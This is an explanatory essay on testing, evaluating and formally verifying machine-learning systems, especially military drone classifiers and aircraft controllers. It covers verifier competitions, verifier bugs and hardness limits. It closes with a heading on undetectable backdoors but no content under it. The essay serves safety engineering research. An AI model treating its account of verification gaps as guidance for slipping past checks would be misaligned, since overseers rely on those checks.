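# Verification and validation of machine-learning systems for high-stakes deployment: what can be solved technically and what cannot

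## Verification, validation and what changes when a system is learned

Engineers verify and validate a system before people depend on it. Verification is checking that the system meets its written requirements. Validation is checking that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. A system can meet every requirement and still fail validation if the requirements leave out something that matters.

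Verification and validation are both harder for machine learning. A conventional programmer writes out the behaviour step by step, whereas a machine-learning developer collects examples of it, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes the rule that the finished model follows, so reviewers cannot read it and compare it with the requirements.

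Engineers, and the armed forces in particular, use the term test and evaluation (T&E) for the organised gathering and judging of evidence about a system before and after it enters service. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) review 240 documented testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They distinguish testing, which produces data about behaviour under stated conditions, from evaluation, which means judging that data against stated criteria. Whether to field the system is a separate decision. Whoever makes it weighs the evaluation against operational need, cost and schedule, and is usually outside the test organisation.

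### A classifier for drone images

One example of a learned system is a program that finds vehicles in drone pictures. It draws a box round each vehicle and labels it a military truck, an ambulance or a civilian car. An analyst uses the marked picture to decide what to examine more closely or, in war, what a weapon may hit. The program is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose constants, called weights, come from training. People labelled many thousands of drone pictures by hand, and the training procedure adjusted the weights a little at a time until the network's labels mostly agreed with theirs.

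One example of such systems comes from Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense set up in April 2017. In its first year, the project adapted commercial algorithms to detect, classify and track objects in drone video, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report on testing in the US Air Force.

A specification states required behaviour precisely enough to check. "Recognise ambulances" is too vague for a tester to check, but "in daylight, without cloud, from a height of 500 to 2,000 metres, correctly label at least 95 of every 100 ambulances" is a specification. The daylight, clear sky and range of heights make up the operating envelope, which is the stated range of conditions that claims about the system cover. Aviation engineers call much the same thing the operational design domain.

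To score the classifier, a tester needs the ground truth, meaning what each vehicle really was, and a test oracle, meaning whatever decides whether an output was right. For a program that adds numbers, the oracle is arithmetic. For the drone classifier, it is usually a person who looked at the same picture. If the vehicle covers twelve pixels, that person may be guessing, and the test then measures how often the classifier agrees with a guess. Pullum, in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, lists the lack of an oracle among the main obstacles to checking learned systems, because for many tasks engineers find it hard or impossible to define the right output for each input.

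### How engineers check conventional software

Unlike the classifier, safety-related airliner software must be traceable to written requirements. The governing guidance is DO-178C, which its drafting committee finished in 2011. Developers sort software into five levels according to the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft, from level A (the most critical) to level E (no safety effect, and no objectives to meet). For levels A to D, the work starts from written requirements. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes the central rule, traceability. Each requirement must be linked to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check those lines, and the results of those tests. Each line of code must also be linked back to a requirement that justifies it.

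The team writes its tests from the requirements and then measures how much of the code they exercise. Take the requirement "warn the crew if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up". Level C software needs tests that run every statement at least once. Here, one test at low altitude with the gear up is enough, and the warning should sound. Level B also needs every decision to come out both ways, so the team adds a test at high altitude with the gear down and confirms that no warning sounds. If the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", both tests would still pass. Level A also needs modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This requires a test at low altitude with the gear down, where the faulty program would sound a false warning.

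Holloway explains in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that coverage of this kind measures how thoroughly the requirement-based tests exercised the code, and is not itself a form of testing. It also exposes code that no requirement led to, which might do something nobody intended.

DO-178C has a good record. Holloway reported in 2012 that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. But DO-178C covers only whether software meets its requirements, which a separate safety process has to supply. Holloway points out that the standard assumes, mostly without saying so, that those requirements include everything needed for safety. If they don't, software can be certified and still be unsafe. DO-178C is therefore nearly all verification, and most of the validation happens earlier, when the requirements are set.

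### Where the process fails for a network

The drone classifier recognises an ambulance using millions of weights together, and the same weights also help it label trucks and cars, so no line of its code corresponds to "recognise an ambulance". The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that a conventional designer derives each lower-level requirement from the one above and can explain the step. It describes these links as "broken" for a learned component, because the lowest-level requirements would have to be the weights themselves, and nobody can derive a weight from a requirement. Durand and his co-authors add that developers would have to trace the weights through the training data, so they would also need to map the data to the requirements.

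*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier European study, which calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". "Statistical" applies here to the inference from "it labelled these ambulances correctly" to "it labels ambulances correctly". A classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same label to the same picture every time, so a tester can repeat a test. (This isn't true of language models that pick their words partly at random.) In the landing-gear program, a tester can read the code and see why a test result at 300 feet also holds at 299. A tester can't read a network in this way, and a small change in the picture may change the label.

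Code coverage does not measure how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The program that runs a network is a short loop over layers that multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results and, in a common design, replaces negative sums with zero. A single picture of an empty field can execute every statement and take both branches of every decision. The same program with random weights would also reach full coverage, even though it could not tell a truck from a tree. Researchers have proposed coverage measures for networks, but according to Pullum none is yet settled practice.

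When a programmer corrects one line of the landing-gear program, engineers can use the trace to find which requirements that line serves and which tests to run again. They can't do this when a network is retrained. If developers add pictures of ambulances in snow and train again, every weight may change, and the system may get worse at recognising ambulances on sand, although nobody changed anything to do with sand. Engineers have a rule of thumb for this, "change anything, change everything". The FAA therefore wants safety assurance for each new version of a learned component, and it treats systems that go on learning in service as a research problem. Project Maven was less strict. The National Academies describe a team that decided how much to retest by the size of the update, and later versions mostly went through a shorter process. Some of that was due to experience, but how far an update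 reaches inside a network is still a matter of judgement, because there is no trace to check.

The code and chips that run the network are ordinary engineering, so conventional methods can still establish that they do the arithmetic correctly, but those methods cannot establish that the learned weights are good.

Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked for a company developing autonomous flight, propose to fill this gap by treating the network as a black box and judging it by its performance, as engineers judge a hardware part. The applicant lists the conditions the system will operate in and the expected proportion of each, and a separate quality team keeps a set of test images that the developers never see. The applicant then estimates how often the network fails across all the listed conditions. In their illustrative table, a landing system is allowed to miss the runway once in 10,000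 approaches. This rate can be tolerable because conventional components bound and monitor the network's output. The proposal is workable, but its argument depends on the list of conditions being complete and the proportions being right, whereas traceability gave a reason for every part of the program.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed the concept of learning assurance, which means systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on data outside its training set. Under the second issue of its concept paper, the agency would initially accept no network trained on labelled examples at the two most critical software levels. It proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in a 2025 notice, and these were still a proposal when EASA (2026) presented its approach to aviation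 authorities in September.

### Three questions that testing can confuse

A model can be checked against a written property. For the drone classifier, one such property is that changing the brightness of any of the pixels in a given picture by up to 2 per cent does not alter the label. There are far too many possible changes to test one by one, but a mathematician or a program can sometimes prove that the property holds for all of them. A mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set is called a formal guarantee.

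A proven property may not express what people want. A classifier that labels every vehicle "civilian car" is provably stable under any change of brightness, but it is useless. Stability was the wrong property to prove, or at least far from enough, and more work on the proof would not reveal this. Someone has to compare the written property with the system's purpose, and nobody has a complete written version of a purpose such as "recognise an ambulance". Project Maven had a plainer form of this problem. It measured its models in detail but had no formal performance requirements, which left very little to verify them against. The National Academies found that acceptance therefore depended mainly on the team and the users agreeing that a model had done adequately under operational conditions.

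The tested conditions may not match the conditions of use. Suppose that all the test pictures show a dry country in summer and the drone then flies over a northern city in January. Even if the test measured the right property and the score is accurate, it is weak evidence of how well the system will work in that city. A difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. It can come from weather, a new camera, different vehicles, or different proportions of the same vehicles.

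The usual way to keep these matters separate is an assurance case, a structured argument linking claims about a system to the evidence for them. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the assurance case that DO-178C implies, and includes context and assumptions among its components, alongside claims, argument and evidence. For the drone classifier, the claim might be that it labels ambulances well enough to help an analyst, and the evidence might be its score on 2,000 pictures. The operating envelope is context, and the accuracy of the human labels is an assumption. The argument has to explain why results on pictures from one place are evidence about flights over another. This is the part teams most easily leave out. Richard and colleagues warn that claims and evidence without a sound argument connecting them create only the appearance of assurance.

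### Errors, accuracy and explanation

A classifier that detects military trucks produces a false positive when it labels something else a military truck, and a false negative when it fails to label a real one. If it also has a label for ambulances, calling an ambulance a military truck is a false positive for military trucks and a false negative for ambulances.

A single accuracy figure does not show which kinds of error a classifier makes. Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass under the drone, and 100 of them are military trucks. The classifier correctly labels 90 of the trucks, but it also labels 495 of the other 9,900 vehicles (5 per cent) as trucks. It is right about 9,495 vehicles, an accuracy of roughly 95 per cent, while a program that never labelled anything a truck would score 99 per cent. The classifier's recall, the share of real trucks it finds, is 90 per cent. Its precision, the share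 of its truck labels that are correct, is only about 15 per cent (90 of 585).

If the same drone flies over an area where half the vehicles are military trucks, and both error rates stay the same, the classifier marks 4,500 of 5,000 trucks and wrongly marks 250 of 5,000 other vehicles. Its precision rises to about 95 per cent, although the network has not changed. An analyst who learned to rely on truck marks in this area would be badly misled in the first one.

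Developers can trade false positives for false negatives. The network gives each label a score, and developers choose the score above which a mark appears on the screen. A higher cut-off gives fewer false positives and more false negatives. Testing can measure both error rates at each cut-off, but where to set it depends on how bad it is to hit an ambulance compared with letting a truck go by, which developers cannot learn from the test data.

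Explainability is a separate requirement. EASA defines it as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, in suitable detail and at a suitable time, on how an application produces its results. A network may label 99 out of 100 vehicles correctly without any explanation of how it did so, while the rule "longer than six metres means military truck" is completely understandable but would label buses as military trucks. An explanation can also be easy to follow but false. For example, the screen might highlight the red cross on a vehicle's roof when the network actually based the label "ambulance" on the hospital car park around it. The label is right, but the explanation is not faithful, because it does not report what produced the output.

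Specialists disagree about how much explanation a safety argument needs. EASA holds that any safety-related AI system should provide it. Durand and colleagues find it useful for debugging but unnecessary for certification, where whole-system performance is what counts. Their view is reasonable if the question is how often a landing system fails over many thousands of approaches. But the drone analyst has to decide about the one vehicle on the screen. A faithful explanation might help the analyst tell whether the system has marked that vehicle wrongly, which a failure rate cannot do.

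### Why conflict is the hardest setting

An opponent in war adapts to a drone classifier, whereas fog does not adapt to a landing system. Troops can cover their trucks, paint them, or park them where ambulances park. Richard and colleagues note that command and control, the directing of forces, combines adversary manipulation with incomplete information. The outputs of a command and control system also pass through operators, whose reliance on the system affects how well it works. A tester can state an operating envelope for such a system, but an opponent has a strong incentive to push it outside that envelope.

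Data for military systems are also scarce. An airline flies the same approaches every day and can record all of them, but an army may have few pictures of the enemy's newest vehicles, and fewer from the place where the next war will happen. The training and test sets therefore both have to stand in for conditions that nobody has photographed.

After an incident, the ground truth is often unavailable. Investigators can examine the wreck of a crashed airliner, but a vehicle hit by a weapon after a classifier marked it as a military truck may lie behind the opponent's lines and may be too damaged to identify. If nobody inspects it, nobody can record a misclassification as a false positive, and the next version of the classifier is trained on data that omits the error.

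## Mathematical proof: what can be guaranteed about a neural network

Unlike a test, a proof about the drone classifier can cover pictures that were never run through it, including pictures that nobody has taken. Such a proof always establishes that, for every input in a set X, the network's output satisfies a property P. For the brightness property described earlier, X is all the pictures that differ from one photograph of an ambulance by at most 2 per cent of full brightness at each pixel, and P is that "ambulance" still gets the highest score. Even for a colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels, which contains 3,072 numbers, X would hold more than 2³⁰⁷² pictures, a 925-digit number.

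A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs X and a property P, and tries to determine whether P holds for every input in X. It may return a proof, return a counterexample (an input in X for which P fails), or run out of time. A verifier is sound if it never returns a proof of something false, and complete if, given enough time, it would always find either a proof or a counterexample.

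### A network with two neurons

A neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum and then replaces a negative result with zero, an operation known as ReLU. Take a network with two neurons and two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

The output is the distance between x1 and x2, so it can never exceed 1. This is obvious to a person, but a program has to derive it.

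The simplest method is interval arithmetic. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's output has the same range, and adding the two ranges gives y ≤ 2. This bound is true but too weak, because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as if they could both output 1 for the same input. The first neuron outputs 1 only when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and the second then outputs 0. Passing ranges through a network layer by layer in this way is the basic form of bound propagation.

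Splitting the problem into cases tightens the bound. If x1 ≥ x2, the second neuron outputs 0 and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x1 < x2, the first neuron outputs 0 and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1 everywhere.

Linear relaxation gets the same answer without splitting. When z = x1 − x2 is between −1 and 1, the bent graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, which joins its end points. Likewise, ReLU(−z) never rises above (1 − z)/2. When the program adds the two lines, z cancels and y ≤ 1 remains. CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, applies this idea to whole networks. It puts a straight line above and below each bent curve, then works back from the output to write the bounds in terms of the inputs, which lets shared terms cancel.

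The lines are loose in the middle, though. When x1 = x2, the true output is 0, but the two lines only show that it is at most 1. This doesn't matter here, because the largest output occurs at the ends of the range. In a deep network, however, the looseness accumulates from layer to layer, and the final bound is often too weak to prove the property.

Branch-and-bound combines relaxation with splitting. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole of X and stops if the bound proves P. Otherwise, it picks a neuron whose sum could be either positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases, and computes a tighter bound for each. It closes every case where the bound proves P and splits the rest again, while also searching for counterexamples. Each split removes one bend, so after finitely many splits the network is linear in every remaining case and the bound is exact. However,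 a network with 300 undecided neurons could need up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance, and a verifier's speed depends on closing large groups of cases early.

Results from VNN-COMP, an annual contest for verifiers, show the gain from splitting. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool included in this year's contest, which searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN-style bounds without splitting. On one set of aircraft networks, SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 true properties, while five tools that also split proved all 139.

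### ACAS Xu: from days to two minutes

Those aircraft networks come from ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. Its logic was originally stored in a lookup table of about 2 gigabytes, too large for the intended hardware, so engineers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, bearing and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each of its five outputs scores one possible piece of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

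In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, a complete verifier, and tested it on these networks. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets neurons' values break the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits into cases only for neurons it has to repair repeatedly. The team wrote ten properties that collision-avoidance experts would expect to hold. One is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the drone.

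Later researchers turned this work into a standard set of 186 problems by checking four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. The original solving times ran from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 contest, each problem had a time limit of 116 seconds, and three tools settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. A tool called nnenum also settled all 186 in 2025 on ordinary processors, so faster graphics chips do not explain all of the gain.

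A counterexample is an encounter in the stated set where the network breaks the stated rule. Engineers still have to judge whether the advice is dangerous or the rule was too strict. Proving all ten properties would not prove that the drone avoids collisions, because each property covers only one piece of advice in one situation.

### How far the tools have got

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a wider range of networks. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. The problems were divided into 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. The winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led from the University of Illinois, which runs linear relaxation and branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems, or 95 per cent, including 1,082 that it solved by finding a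 counterexample.

That 95 per cent needs some care. A single benchmark built on tiny text classifiers supplied 1,080 of the problems, and without it the share falls to 92 per cent. The teams also voted on which benchmarks would count as regular. The results for individual benchmarks are more informative:

| Benchmark | Weights in each network | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
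| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about turn advice | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence keeps its class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to all pixels keep the label | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Tiny changes to all pixels keep the label | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Tiny changes to all pixels keep the label | 175 of 200 |
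| VGG-16 | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them keep the label | 18 of 18 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of its problems. Some of those problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons always positive or always zero, so the verifier has few undecided neurons to split into cases. The transformer problems allow every pixel to change by one brightness step out of 255, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, had already removed the easy ones. Transformers also contain nonlinear operations more complicated than ReLU. The Relusplitter benchmark uses networks that have been rewritten into equivalent ones with more undecided neurons, which makes the same properties harder to prove.

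In 2026 the contest grew to 13 tools and 3,373 regular problems, of which α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 (94 per cent). On the CIFAR-100 networks, the number it solved rose from 129 to 160 out of 200, although the test images may have differed between the years.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, a method called certified training. Kaulen contributed six such networks to the 2026 contest, and their results show that this training can reduce accuracy. One network sorts small pictures into ten classes and labels 83.5 per cent of the test pictures correctly. For 66.0 per cent, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label is right and stays right under any change of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255 at each pixel. A further 6.6 per cent timed out after 1,000 seconds each. A wider version of the network was slightly more accurate (85.4 per cent), but the proofs covered only 60.3 per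 cent and the timeouts rose to 14.3 per cent. When Kaulen trained the narrower design to withstand changes of 8 steps, its accuracy fell to 57.2 per cent, which is too low to be much use to an analyst, and the proofs covered 35.5 per cent.

### Verifiers make mistakes

A verifier is a program and can have bugs, which are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to most difficult problems in advance. The α,β-CROWN team therefore built a benchmark in which every property was false by design, with a counterexample hidden where the usual search methods would miss it. In 2025 it had 50 problems. NeuralSAT, which finished second overall, returned "proofs" of 12 of them, and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, returned 18. Kaulen and colleagues think any such proof probably results from a bug.

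The number of errors across the whole 2025 contest depends on how the organisers checked counterexamples. Under their strict rule, a counterexample counted only if it broke the property, with no tolerance, when they ran it on their own machine. A looser rule also accepted counterexamples that came within a millionth. The strict rule gave 55 wrong answers for a tool called SobolBox, 5 for NeuralSAT and 2 for CORA. The looser rule gave 437 for SobolBox, 20 for CORA, 19 for NNV (from Vanderbilt University), 17 for NeuralSAT and 2 for PyRAT. The other tools' errors are a greater concern than SobolBox's, because SobolBox works by sampling and its developer does not present its positive answers as sound. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV returned proofs for 190 of the 200 problems and came first under the strict rule. Under the looser rule, other tools' counterexamples refuted 19 of those proofs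 and NNV came last.

In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, NeuralSAT had 94 and Agate had 955. Agate's developer traced invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that wrote them out, so its total is not a count of false proofs. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Two developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

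Anyone relying on a proof for safety would want more assurance than a verifier's good contest record. The verifier could output its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. The contest organisers want to require this eventually but do not yet.

### Proofs about real numbers, networks in floating point

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot store 16,777,217. If a program adds −16,777,216, 16,777,216 and 1 from left to right, it gets 1. If it adds the last two first, it gets 0. A network adds up thousands of products for every neuron, and different chips and software libraries add them in different orders. The same network can therefore give slightly different scores for the same picture on two machines, and when two labels are nearly tied, the chosen label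 can change.

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, a problem they had not noticed in earlier contests. The organisers changed the rules for 2026 so that a counterexample's input must lie exactly within X. If its output violates the property only when a tolerance of one ten-thousandth is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference computation also rounds and the answer in cases very close to the boundary depends on the machine.

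PyRAT, from the French research agency CEA, soundly accounts for rounding when it runs on ordinary processors. An easier precaution is to prove that "ambulance" scores higher than "military truck" by a margin larger than any rounding error on the drone's hardware. This only works if engineers know the hardware. Developers also often compress a network to 8-bit weights before they put it on a small aircraft. The compressed network is a different function and needs its own proof.

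### Networks inside control loops

VNN-COMP mostly covers networks on their own, but a flight controller's output changes the aircraft's position, which becomes part of the controller's next input. Proving a property of one output does not show where the aircraft will be after fifty outputs. Another annual contest, ARCH-COMP, has a category for controllers in this kind of feedback loop, with five tools and 12 benchmarks in 2025. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools on the same 12 benchmarks.

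The tools start from a set of possible states, such as all positions and speeds within a small range. They bound what the network could output for any of those states, then use the equations of motion to enclose every state the vehicle could be in a fraction of a second later. They repeat this until the time limit. The enclosure, called the reachable set, is always somewhat too large, and the excess carries over into the next step. On a spacecraft-docking benchmark, the simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew too large to prove anything.

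The controllers are small, and the one for a quadrotor drone has three hidden layers of 64 neurons. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that this controller brings the drone to a target height and keeps it there over a five-second flight. Across its 23 tasks, CORA completed proofs for 14, found violations in 7 and left 2 undecided. One of the proofs, for balancing a pole on a cart, holds only for a range of starting states cut to 40 per cent of the original in each dimension.

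How a controller was trained can affect verification time more than its size does. One benchmark has two controllers of the same design that steer a robot around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one with ordinary training and about 2 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

The VerticalCAS benchmark, a relative of ACAS Xu, adds a pilot to the control loop. Nine small networks advise the pilot to climb, descend or do nothing. The pilot's aircraft starts out descending, with another aircraft 129 to 133 feet below, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the next ten seconds. With an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved that they do if the pilot always picks the middle of the accelerations that the advice allows. It found a violation if the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft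 closest together. The networks are the same in both cases, so the proof depends partly on how the pilot is assumed to respond.

VerticalCAS also shows how a property can differ from the danger it is meant to represent. The aircraft start 25 seconds from meeting horizontally, but the property covers only the first ten seconds. A violation is therefore not itself a near-collision, and proving the property does not rule out a near-collision in the remaining fifteen seconds.

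Every proof of this kind also depends on the equations of motion. An airplane benchmark sets both the mass and the strength of gravity to 1 and includes the aerodynamic forces in the controller's outputs. This is reasonable for comparing tools, but we could conclude very little about a real airplane from a proof about this one. Smaller modelling choices can also change the results. The tool immrax treats the controller as reacting continuously, whereas the other tools update it at fixed intervals, and in 2025 this led to different results on two of the 12 benchmarks.

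### Randomised smoothing

Another approach avoids looking inside the network at all. In randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, the developer adds random noise to every number in a picture, runs the network and records the label. After many repetitions with fresh noise, the system outputs the most common label. The noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common label has probability at least pA, and every other label has probability at most pB, then the majority label is the same for every picture within a distance R of the original:

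R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their pixel values. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because the variable falls below 1.28 nine times in ten. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

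The formula is derived from the worst possible network. Changing the picture by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The majority label loses the most probability if its region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. Its probability then falls from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). In the example, at d = 0.64 this is Φ(1.28 − 1.28) = 0.5. By the same reasoning, the runner-up has risen to 0.5, so the vote is tied. Any other network keeps its majority up to at least that distance.

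A radius of 0.64 is small for a large picture. VGG-16 takes 150,528 numbers as input. If each runs from 0 to 1 and all of them change by the same amount, a radius of 0.64 allows each to change by 0.0017, less than half a step on a 255-step brightness scale. The property from the start of this section, a change of up to 2 per cent at every pixel, would need a radius of about 7.8. More noise would increase the radius, but noise with σ = 0.5 already hides much of the picture, and accuracy falls as the noise increases.

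Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so developers estimate it from samples, and the guarantee becomes statistical. If 1,000 noisy copies of a picture all get the same label, the developer can be 99.9 per cent confident that pA is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.2 when σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies all agreeing, the radius rises only to about 1.9. Running the network that many times takes a lot of computing for a single picture, and far too much for live video. The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote, not to a single run of the original network.

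In return, smoothing works for a network of any size that a developer can run repeatedly. Some verification teams now make a similar trade-off. NNV and its successor n2v include conformal prediction, which samples inputs from X and computes bounds that will hold for another random input with a stated probability. It scales better than their exact methods. But a bound that holds for nearly all random inputs may fail for an input that an opponent searches for, so in war this is a much weaker assurance than a proof.

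### Large models and real objects

The largest network in these contests has 138 million weights. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, more than a thousand times as many. Sasaki and colleagues list very large networks among the cases that current methods cannot handle. Benchmark designers make simplifications even for networks of modest size. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have two or three layers and are right about 60 per cent of the time. Another benchmark is based on YOLO, a widely used object detector and the closest thing in the contest to the drone classifier. The benchmark's designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and used pictures of 52 by 52 pixels.

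Language classifiers are verified in a similar way. In safeNLP, a large model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights then classifies the list. One task is to recognise when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human. The verifier checks only the small network, for every point in a box drawn round reworded versions of a sentence. In 2025, 647 of the 1,080 properties were false, even though the developers had trained the networks to withstand rewording. A proof of any of the other 433 doesn't cover a rewording that the large model places outside the box. The NeuralSAT team published early work in 2026 on bounding GPT-type models directly.

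Most of these properties cover only small changes in pixel values, a limitation that faster verifiers would not remove. A photograph of the truck under a net, or of the ambulance from behind, differs from the original by far more than 2 per cent at many pixels, so the proof does not cover it.

Researchers have begun to describe X in physical terms. The MetaRoom benchmark covers camera movements, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 problems in 2025. The movements are only around a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, and the benchmark converts them back into a range for each pixel. Another method uses a second network to generate the pictures fed to the first. In one benchmark, the generator takes the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws what a car's camera would see. The verifier then checks whether the system's estimate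 of the distance is close enough for every setting in a small range. Three tools solved all 21 of these problems in 2025.

With an image generator, engineers can state a property about distance, position or angle, which is much closer to what users care about. But the proof covers only the images that the generator can draw. If the generator has never learned to draw snow or camouflage nets, the proof does not apply to images that contain them. Only a comparison with real photographs can show how much the generator leaves out.

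## Impossibility and hardness results

Better verifiers and image generators will let engineers prove more about a network, but some of the remaining obstacles are mathematical results. People often quote these results without their assumptions, which makes them sound broader than they are.

### Why verification is hard in the worst case

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input to a given network satisfies a list of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. A verifier solves this problem when it searches for a counterexample, with conditions that require the input to be in the set X and the output to violate property P.

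A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with that feature. Checking is easy here, because anyone can run the network on the proposed input. To show the hardness, Katz and colleagues translated a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into networks. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the solver has to make each variable true or false so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can evaluate this clause:

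y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

If a and b are 0 and c is 1, the inner sum is 0 and y = 0, so the clause fails. In every other case the sum is at least 1, the ReLU gives 0 and y = 1. A network for a 50-clause puzzle has 50 such neurons and adds their outputs. An input that makes the total 50 solves the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

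Network inputs can be fractions, so the translation must also force each input to be 0 or 1. The extra piece printed in the paper also allows values in between. A simple fix is to require x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which, for x from 0 to 1, holds only at 0 and 1.

It follows that no verifier is fast on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false but nobody has disproved. The theorem concerns the worst case, and a network trained to recognise ambulances is not built to encode a hard logic problem. Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many of the neurons, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more. This is why verifiers can settle the ACAS Xu problems. The theorem also does not rule out fast methods that sometimes give no answer, such as interval arithmetic.

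A single input can show that a network violates a property, but a proof that no such input exists may be enormous. If another widely held conjecture is true, some true properties of networks have no short proof. This limits the plan to have verifiers output proofs that a simpler program can check.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice published a more absolute result in 1953. No algorithm, however long it runs, can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

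No checker can always tell whether a program will ever output "fire". Suppose one could. For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q silently and then outputs "fire". The new program outputs "fire" exactly when Q finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

Rice's theorem rules out a verification method that works on every program, and *The Verification Gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites it as a reason why universal verification of general-purpose AI is impossible. The theorem does not apply to a fixed ReLU network like the drone classifier, because its proof depends on programs that might run forever, and such a network always stops after the same number of steps. Splitting every neuron into its two linear cases leaves a finite list of combinations to check, so Katz and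 colleagues could prove that their procedure can always finish with the right answer. A complete check might still take too long to be practical.

The theorem does bear on agentic systems, in which a model pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and memory. If such systems can write and run programs with no limit on time or storage, no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it will ever send a given command. Developers can still prove the answer for a particular system, just as programmers prove that a particular loop ends. They can also cap the steps and memory, which makes the question decidable, though answering it may take far too much computation.

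### Backdoors that a buyer cannot find

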